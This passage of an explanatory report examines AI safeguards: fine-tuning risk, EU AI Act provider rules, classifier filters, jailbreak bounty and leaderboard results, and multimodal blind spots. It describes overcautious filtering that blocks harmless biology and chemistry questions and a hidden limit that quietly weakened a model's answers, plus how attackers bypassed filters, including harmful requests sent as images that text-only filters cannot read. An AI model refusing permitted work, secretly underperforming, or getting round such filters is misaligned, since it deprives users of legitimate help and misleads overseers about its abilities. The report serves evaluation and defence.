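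O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to find the right papers could also read them without the model. That makes this failure less serious for facts that are easy to look up. The argument is weaker if the hard part is understanding or applying the papers, which a capable model might do well.

Filtering training data also does little to prevent bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to attack as a result. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents and is lost when they are removed. A tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere in its training data. If they are right, filtering protects against some of the abilities that fine-tuning might add, but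 not against emergent misalignment or the loss of refusals.

Even for knowledge, 10,000 steps is a modest barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. Good training data may be harder to get. The research dataset used in the attack, together with its accompanying exam, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would require rarer expertise.

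It is also unclear how well the method works at larger scale. The filtered models were small and had not been trained as chatbots. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as a similar model without that reduction. Reducing the data on a subject may not be enough, since a large model can learn a lot from what remains.

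### The one-third rule

A fine-tuned model can be more dangerous than the original, so someone has to be responsible for the added risk. The EU AI Act places the main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". A company that fine-tunes someone else's model therefore needs to know whether it has become the provider of a new one.

The EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, proposed a simple threshold in a 2025 consultation. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, explains that a company would become a provider if its modification used at least a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 10^24. A hospital that fine-tuned the model with 10^21 operations would be far below it, while a company that used 1.2 × 10^24 operations for more training would become a provider.

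The draft also had a rule to stop companies from splitting up a large training run. If the original training and the modification together crossed 10^25 operations for the first time, the modifier would also take on the duties for models with systemic risk. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would cross that threshold after another 2 × 10^24, even though the modification used less than a third as many operations as the original training.

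The European Commission published its final guidelines on July 18, 2025. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The company's duties then cover only the modification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that significance is judged case by case. The one-third figure remains as an indication of when a change is significant rather than a strict definition.

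With a number like this, a small company can work out which rules apply to it without hiring a safety laboratory, and thousands of harmless fine-tunes need no legal analysis. The AI Office was trying to keep the rules from hindering ordinary use.

But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used new training text equal to about 0.06% of the original 550 billion tokens. A third of the original would have been 183 billion tokens, or 600 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues considered their attack unusually extensive, and most fine-tuning that removes refusals involves far less training. Conversely, a company might use enormous amounts of computing power to teach a model to write better Finnish without changing its dangerous abilities.

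The one-third threshold also allows more computation as models grow. If training the original model took 10^26 operations, a company could use 3 × 10^25 to modify it and remain below the threshold. That is three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch poses a systemic risk.

### Judging the change instead of the cost

In *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring how much a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's, as one part of deciding whether it is new. An evaluator can compare the two models' profiles of abilities or their answers to individual questions. The study also considers indirect measures, such as the amount of data and computing power used.

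Comparing individual answers is more sensitive than comparing overall scores. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right both before and after fine-tuning. If it now correctly answers the 20 questions it used to get wrong, but fails 20 that it used to get right, its score is the same but 40 of its results have changed. Results normally vary somewhat between runs of an unchanged model, so evaluators would have to measure that variation first.

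Behaviour is closer than computing power to what regulators care about, but somebody has to choose and run the tests that measure it. The original eight questions for emergent misalignment would have missed the effect of insecure code in the 2026 comparison, and almost any standard test would miss a hidden trigger. A large change in behaviour is also not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that has learned to answer in Finnish may give different answers to nearly everything.

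Hacker and Holweg argue for keeping the one-third computing threshold and adding a structured review of what could go wrong, similar to those engineers already use to list the ways a product might fail. A company would usually count as a provider if it met the threshold or if the review found a major new risk. The review would apply to every kind of modification, including those that involve no training.

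| Modification | Likely result under Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|
| New system prompt | Not substantial, unless it calls for something like hate speech or deception |
| Document search over an ordinary company archive | Not substantial |
| Document search over a nuclear regulator's files | Possibly substantial, because of the consequences |
| Light fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | Usually not substantial |
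| Light fine-tuning on hateful or badly biased data | Substantial, even at very low cost |
| Changing the weights to remove refusals | Substantial |
| Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one | Generally a new model |

Their strongest example is a company that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on posts from a hateful internet forum. The fine-tuning might use far less than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company is not a provider, it has no duty to assess the new risks, and the original developer may not know that the modified model exists, so nobody would be responsible for checking it.

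This approach takes more work than counting operations. Small companies would have to carry out the review, and two reviewers might disagree about what counts as a major risk. But Hacker and Holweg are right that a small dataset doesn't guarantee a small change, and a brief review seems worth the effort to catch the low-compute modifications that matter most.

The Act already regulates some changes according to their effects. If a company substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as one for screening job applicants, the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the change must be one the first assessment did not plan for, and that it must affect the system's compliance with the rules or alter its intended purpose. The amount of computing power used for the change is irrelevant. New legal duties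 can even apply to a system whose weights stay the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a system designed for low-risk work that somebody repurposes for a high-risk area.

These rules decide who has legal duties, not whether an old safety result still holds. The hospital with the discharge letters may never become a provider, but its model may have lost refusals that the original developer tested. Hacker and Holweg recommend that the developer test the original model in general conditions and that the customer test the modified one where people will use it. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original. If a patient receives dangerous advice, investigators can then put the same question to both versions many times. If only the fine-tuned version gives that advice, the hospital's changes are the likely cause.

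## How input and output filters work and what they add

A hosted model's filters can stay in place when a customer fine-tunes the model, but not every product has filters. François and colleagues note that most closed models offered through an API have some built-in filters, while a developer who builds on open weights usually has to add them.

### The route of a request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to obtain a restricted chemical. An input filter reads the request, usually along with the earlier conversation, and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the service intervenes before the main model writes anything. Otherwise the model receives the request, and may refuse because of its own training. If it answers, an output filter scores the reply on its way to the user. Each filter can check only what it receives, so a filter that reads only text can't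 check an attached picture.

When a filter flags a request or reply, the service can block it and show a standard refusal, or rewrite it, for example by removing the dangerous part. It can also reroute the request to a weaker model. Many services also keep a record of flagged requests and replies so staff can look for repeated attempts from one account.

Checking the output is difficult because chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that checked only complete replies would act after the user had already seen them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's solution, an output filter that estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The service stops the reply as soon as that probability crosses a set threshold.

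Even an accurate filter needs software that acts on its decisions. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of a filter, one participant seemed to defeat it completely because of a programming error. The filter flagged the harmful replies, but the error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Testing the filter alone on saved replies would not have revealed the error.

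### Word lists, classifiers and probes

Rule-based filters, such as lists of banned words, take almost no computing power to run, and anyone can see why they blocked something. But a rule against the word "pathogen" would block a nursing student's question as well as a would-be attacker's, and it would miss a dangerous request that didn't use the word.

A trained classifier, often a small language model, can recognise a dangerous request even if its wording isn't on a blocklist, but it still makes many mistakes. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested several openly available classifiers on 282 harmful replies. Five of them caught between 65% and 76%, even though nobody had altered the replies to fool them.

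Other filters use the main model's activations instead of the text. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed x, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

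A single unusual token can make a probe produce a high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighbouring tokens. Fine-tuning the main model changes its activations, which may make an unchanged probe less accurate. The provider would then have to test the probe again.

A service can combine a cheap filter with an expensive one in a cascade. The cheap filter checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

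cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap filter, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of exchanges that the cheap filter passes on. In one of Anthropic's cascades, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of using the expensive filter on everything. A later version used a probe as the cheap filter and passed on 5.5%. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the total fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

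The first filter, which uses less compute, can be overcautious because users don't notice when it sends an exchange to the second filter. But if it fails to flag a harmful exchange, the second filter never checks it. Testing the second filter alone would therefore overestimate how much the cascade catches.

### Misses, false refusals and rare harms

A filter's operator chooses the threshold, the score at which the filter acts. Lowering it means the filter misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic set the thresholds of its early version for maximum protection, and the filters would have refused about 44% of claude.ai traffic. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false refusals, then looked for the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits.

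Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why a developer might block some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin". If a filter allows only requests that look very clearly safe, it is less likely to let a dangerous one through by mistake. A minor jailbreak may also unlock only requests within the margin, whose answers are of little use for an attack.

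The right margin depends partly on what the model can do. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but reports that the model's filters still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. This was possible because a better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives, while moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

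False refusals are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- Harmful requests flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 / 5,095 ≈ 2%

About 98% of the people whose requests the filter flags have done nothing wrong, so closing an account after one flag would be unfair. A reviewer would have to read about 54 flagged requests to find each harmful one. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

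A test can easily hide this problem. If half the requests in a test set were harmful, about 99.5% of the original filter's flags would be correct, because harmful requests are much more common there than in real traffic. Testers therefore need a large sample of real traffic to find out how often a filter will inconvenience users.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented filters, Constitutional Classifiers, are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes what to allow and what to block. One version allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes examples of allowed and blocked requests and replies, and software translates and paraphrases them to add variety. The classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules,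 generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

The 2025 study tested two versions. For the early one, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most harmful requests in a subject. A universal jailbreak is more worrying than a single bad answer because making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker would need reliable help with most of them. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the more successful reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filters.

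The early version would have refused 44% of real traffic, so it was impractical as a product. Anthropic then built an improved version aimed at chemical weapons and tested it automatically on attacks using techniques left out of its training. The model blocked 14% of these attacks without the classifiers and 95% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. These are good results, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the early version and the low refusal rate came from the improved one, so the study did not show that one system could both withstand those attacks and rarely refuse real traffic.

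The 2026 successor came closer. Further testing had shown that some attacks produced replies that seemed harmless when a filter checked them without the request, so Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which checks the two together. It worked better but needed 50% more compute, which the company developed the cascades to reduce. Outsiders tried to get each system to answer eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

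| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

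The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, which makes it much easier for a company to check all its traffic. Its refusal rate is also far below the 0.38 percentage points of 2025, but the new design explains only a small part of that drop, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison.

There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to defeat. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If the system were no better than the older design, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The attackers, questions and rewards also changed somewhat between tests. The final system is probably stronger than the older one, but one vulnerability is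 too little data to estimate by how much.

Such results need careful interpretation. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Claude Fable 5: one product, two models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation, in which somebody uses a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic told users whenever a request was rerouted, and reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

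Users' experiences varied widely around that average. Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to catch almost everything in biology, so a biology student would have constantly received answers from the weaker model, while a novelist might never have received one. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to Opus 4.8.

Rerouting makes a false alarm less harmful because the student still gets an answer from a capable model. The developer can therefore use a more cautious threshold than it could if it refused every flagged request. Rerouting doesn't reduce the harm from a missed jailbreak, because a dangerous request that the filters fail to flag still reaches the stronger model.

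Rerouting also makes test results harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers scored a product that sent questions blocked by Fable 5's filters to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. One tester, Vals AI, used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The product scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8's answers counted and 55.56% when every blocked question counted as a failure. About 38 of the 93 points therefore came from Opus 4.8. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would have done if it had answered every question.

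The results also depended on how testers accessed the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically rerouted flagged requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but the programming interface refused them unless the customer had turned rerouting on. The coding app recorded rerouting only in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

These switches left a record, but Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models, as Willison (2026) noted, quoting the system card, and it did not tell users when this happened. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made them visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit is worse for a tester than a refusal, because a deliberately weakened answer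 looks just like a lack of ability.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters and used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It tested the findings on less capable models, which could do the same things, and concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin. That seems a reasonable reading of what the technique produced, although Anthropic had the most to lose.

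Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. In August, within two months of the launch, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards and cut biology blocks by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules with expert advice, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, rather than simply raising the threshold. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

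### When several layers fail together

A service with filters has several chances to stop a harmful answer. The chance that all of them fail is

harm rate = P(input filter misses) × P(model complies, given that the input filter missed) × P(output filter misses, given both)

The conditions after "given" are easy to overlook. Suppose a company tests each part separately. The input filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the model complies with 20%, and the output filter misses 10% of harmful replies. If the failures are independent, the harm rate is

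0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%

But the requests that get past the input filter are not a random sample. They are the ones that look harmless, perhaps because someone worked hard to disguise them, and they may look harmless to the model and the output filter too. If the model complies with 60% of them and the output filter misses half of the resulting replies, the harm rate is

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%

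Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 30 would succeed instead of 2. The company could measure every part correctly and still underestimate the harm rate by a factor of 15. To avoid this, it has to send the same difficult requests through the whole service.

Repeated attempts make the difference more serious. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% at the lower rate and 78% at the higher one. This is one reason to monitor accounts as well as individual requests.

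Sharma and colleagues used a sample of attacks from their bounty programme to measure how the success rate changed as they added layers of protection. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model trained to refuse. Adding an input filter lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training may have helped so little because the attackers had often changed the questions until they no longer seemed harmful. The output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers, but these figures don't show whether it would stop a larger share of the attacks that the input filter normally catches.

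A developer can try to make the layers fail on different requests. Anthropic trained its input filter partly to catch attempts to get around the output filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe needed far less compute. A second filter is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first, because two similar filters may mostly make the same mistakes.

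The formula counts every harmful answer equally, although some are much less useful to an attacker than others. Two attacks on Anthropic's older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker using them would have received worse help than the model could normally give. But developers can't rely on this effect, since more recent research suggests it disappears as models improve.

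### How to test a filter

A good test of a filter measures both the harmful content it misses and the harmless requests it blocks. To measure false refusals, Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of real traffic and recorded what it would have blocked. Such a test is realistic and easy to run, but an overall rate can hide a higher rate of false refusals in a particular subject. The 2025 classifiers, for example, affected harmless chemistry questions more noticeably than ordinary conversations.

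Misses are harder to measure because attackers adapt. A fixed set of harmful requests tests the filter only on those requests, while a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. Safety scores also depend on whether evaluators count average or worst-case results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on different versions of the same harmful requests. When they counted only each model's worst result on each request, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. An attacker needs only one version to work, so the worst case is often closer to the real risk.

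In its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, FAR.AI proposed that every leading developer's models should withstand common, publicly known jailbreak techniques and simple combinations of them. The standard covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading models against it through their programming interfaces, with whatever protections the developers had in place. They used 360 harmful requests and 1,500 combinations of techniques, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

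| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The random search still found the same weak points, so a cheap automatic test can be useful for comparing models even though it badly underestimates what a skilled attacker could do. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the actual cost of an attack.

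The grading was also somewhat lenient towards the models. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with people on 600 replies and found that the automatic graders missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks but wrongly counted a failed attack as a success only 2.3% of the time. The true totals for the two weaker models may therefore be higher.

FAR.AI recommends independent input and output filters, along with monitors that use the model's activations and its written reasoning. Several developers already use these defences, so the standard requires nothing experimental. Failing it is strong evidence of poor protection, but passing it is much weaker evidence that protection is good. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to a model's responses, which take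 more resources but can work better against strong safeguards.

Public competitions test adaptation directly, because people can learn from each failure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on one that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to misbehave. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At a rate of 0.3%, someone who makes 230 attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success, if every attempt is equally likely to work. But one success in such a contest is much less serious than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts.

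*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would be based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On this scale, the Amazon researchers' bypass would probably score low for added ability, since weaker models could do the same things.

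Determined experts have repeatedly broken strong safeguards. Davies writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team's testers eventually broke every leading system they examined, although newer systems took much more effort. Bounty testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that researchers have nevertheless found a universal jailbreak that made the model help with cyberattacks.

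## What "multimodal" means and how it widens the test

Developers use "multimodal" for several different things, including products that accept pictures and speech as well as text. If testers type every request, their results cover only part of such a product. Similarly, a filter that reads only text can't check a picture.

### Four meanings of one word

"Multimodal" can mean that a product accepts several kinds of input or that it produces several kinds of output. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the three GPT-5.6 models take text and images but answer only in text, so they are multimodal only in the first sense.

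"Multimodal" can also describe how a developer built the product. The developer can train one model on text, images and sound, so that a single set of weights handles them all, or put several models behind one interface. In a simple voice assistant, one model turns speech into text, another writes an answer and a third reads it aloud.

The difference matters to a tester, though a user may not notice it. The middle model in that voice assistant receives only a transcript, so its results on written requests are a fair guide to how it will respond. But the transcript may contain mistakes, and it won't show that the caller is crying.

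A product can also move from one design to the other. ChatGPT used to create pictures with DALL·E, a separate image model. In 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that already wrote the chatbot's answers. Users could now upload a picture and get back an altered version, which safety results for DALL·E could not cover. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) warned that the change brought new risks, partly because of this ability.

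### What counts as a separate modality

Researchers also disagree about where one modality ends and another begins. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, treats a modality as a way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon. Modalities range from raw to abstract. A speech recording is near the raw end, and a transcript is more abstract.

Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021), in *What is Multimodality?*, reject two common ways of defining a modality. The first uses the human senses, which separates speech from writing but puts a photograph and a page of text in the same modality. The second uses the way a computer encodes information, which separates photographs from text but also separates two copies of one photograph in different file formats.

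A person reads a screenshot of a sentence just as they would read the sentence in a text file. But a computer receives the screenshot as a grid of pixels and the text file as a string of characters, and needs very different programming to get the same information from each.

Parcalabescu and colleagues define multimodality relative to a task. A task is multimodal if its inputs or outputs reach the learning system in different formats, or if they consist of "distinct types of atomic units of information". Two inputs are of the same type if each could be converted into the other, one to one, without losing anything the task needs. Infrared and visible-light photographs meet this condition, so they count as one modality. Speech and text count as one if the task needs only the words and software transcribes the speech first, but as two if the task also needs the speaker's hesitation or tone.

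On this view, whether an input is multimodal depends on what the system is used for. An assistant that gives weather forecasts loses little by working from transcripts, but one that talks to suicidal callers could miss a warning sign in a caller's voice. The definition is less useful for finding the cause of a failure, because it ignores what happens to an input before the learning system receives it. If transcription removes the warning sign, a tester needs to examine that step too.

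### The EU's criterion and four products

The EU also uses modality to help decide which AI models are general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines use two criteria, which are training that took more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. A comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), shows that an earlier draft suggested 10^22 operations, a tenth as many.

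The modality part of this criterion concerns only what a model produces. A text-only chatbot meets it, but a model that only recognises faces does not, however much computing power its training took. Adding image input to a chatbot doesn't affect whether it meets this part, though it gives testers much more to check.

The definitions of "multimodal" apply differently to four OpenAI products. GPT-4o is an older model that handled text, images and speech. GPT-5.6 Sol is the flagship model OpenAI released in July 2026. GPT-Live-1 is a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time and passes complex work to other models, as OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains. ChatGPT Images 2.5 creates and edits pictures.

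| Product | Main inputs | Main outputs | Construction | Multimodal relative to the task? | Meets the EU's modality criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text, images, speech | Text, images, speech | One main model | Yes, if the task combines them | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text, images | Text | One main model | Yes for a question about a photo, no for a purely written one | Yes, through text |
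| GPT-Live-1 | Speech | Speech | A voice model and the models it delegates to | No for a purely spoken conversation | Yes, through spoken language |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Text, images | Images | An image model and separate models that check requests and pictures | Yes for editing a photo from written instructions | Yes, through images |

All four meet the EU's modality criterion, so a tester can't use it to decide which of them need testing with pictures or with speech.

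### From one kind of test to 49

A request can use any combination of the inputs that a product accepts, and an answer can use any combination of its outputs. With m kinds of input and n kinds of output, the number of input-output pairs is

pairs = (2^m − 1) × (2^n − 1)

Three kinds of input give 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, leaving out the empty one: text, image, audio, text with image, text with audio, image with audio, and all three together. If the product can also answer in any of these combinations, there are 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of input and output, and a test with only written requests and written answers covers one of them. Adding video to both input and output would raise the total to 15 × 15 = 225.

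Most products need far fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol has three pairs, because a user can send text, an image or both, and the answer is always text.

Even 49 is too low, because it leaves out which input contains the request. Someone can type a harmful question and attach a holiday photo, or type something innocuous and attach a picture of the harmful question. Both are text with an image, but they test different things. Each of the three inputs can be absent, be present but irrelevant, or contain at least part of the request. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements, eight of which contain no request. The other 19, each with seven possible kinds of answer, give 133 cases.

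### Why good results on text may not carry over

This matters mainly because a model that refuses a written request may not always refuse the same request in a picture or a recording. There are three main reasons to think so, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Teaching a language model to process images or audio usually takes further training, which can weaken the refusals it learned from text. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chatbot on even ordinary instruction data could do this, so the risk is plausible for images and audio. But their experiments used only text, so they don't show how much training on other modalities would weaken refusals.

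Tests of finished models suggest the outcome varies widely. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly released model that accepts text and images. Without any filter, it gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests when they were sent as text and 6% when they were sent as pictures of the same text. Another open model, Pixtral-12B, gave harmful answers to 60% of the picture requests. Image training may have contributed to Pixtral's poor result, or the model may never have had strong refusal training. To separate these explanations, a developer would need to give the same written requests to one model before and after its image training.

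OpenAI's speech results are more encouraging. GPT-Live-1 did at least as well as its predecessor on harmful requests that OpenAI had converted into artificial speech, and the company took strong results on this test as a sign that safety training was carrying over to clear-cut spoken risks. It cautioned that real conversations, which are longer and more ambiguous, might go differently.

The second reason is that an image and a text can each be harmless alone but cause harm together. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a politician and types "put him in handcuffs outside a courthouse". The photograph is harmless, and the instruction would be too if it referred to a cartoon character. Together they could produce a convincing fake news picture. Filters that check the photograph and the instruction separately could prevent this only by blocking every picture of the politician or every request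 for handcuffs.

The number of combinations also makes this problem hard to test. A tester with 100 images and 100 instructions can check them separately in 200 tests, but checking every pair would take 10,000.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a safeguard against such edits. The service analyses the uploaded image and the written request together, then checks the finished picture before showing it to the user. OpenAI's published results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the joint analysis adds.

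Finally, a filter may not receive the input that carries the request. This is the best documented of the three because Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate it.

### The same words as text and as pixels

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, each in two forms. The first was ordinary text with no image. The second was a picture of the same words, with only a fixed, neutral sentence as the text input. They did not disguise the words in either form, so disguised wording can't explain any request that a filter missed.

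They put three input filters in front of the model, one at a time. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL accepts text and images.

| Filter | What it can read | Blocked as text | Blocked as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text and images | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

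The zero block rates are certain here because neither text filter can process images, and the test software removed the picture before calling them. Ordinarily, zero blocks in 100 attempts could still mean that a filter catches perhaps as many as 3% of requests.

A low block rate on harmful requests can also mean that a filter is inaccurate, so Zhang and colleagues tested harmless requests too. The two text filters blocked none of the 300 requests in pictures, of which 100 were harmful, 100 were ordinary, and 100 were harmless but looked suspicious. These filters never receive the picture, so more training on dangerous text would not help them.

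WildGuard scored 100 out of 100 on harmful written requests, but its block rate was only 22 percentage points lower on harmless requests that looked suspicious, which implies that it blocked about 78 of those 100. Its block rate on ordinary harmless requests was 87 points lower than on harmful ones, which implies about 13 blocks. A developer who chose WildGuard for its perfect score could frustrate many users by blocking their harmless requests.

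The effect of the blind spot depends on the model behind the filter. Qwen3-VL-8B refused most of the requests on its own, so few harmful answers came through even when the filter did nothing. Pixtral-12B refused much less often. Without a filter, it gave harmful answers to 60% of the picture requests, and the two text filters barely changed that rate (59% and 61%). GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, reduced it to 2%.

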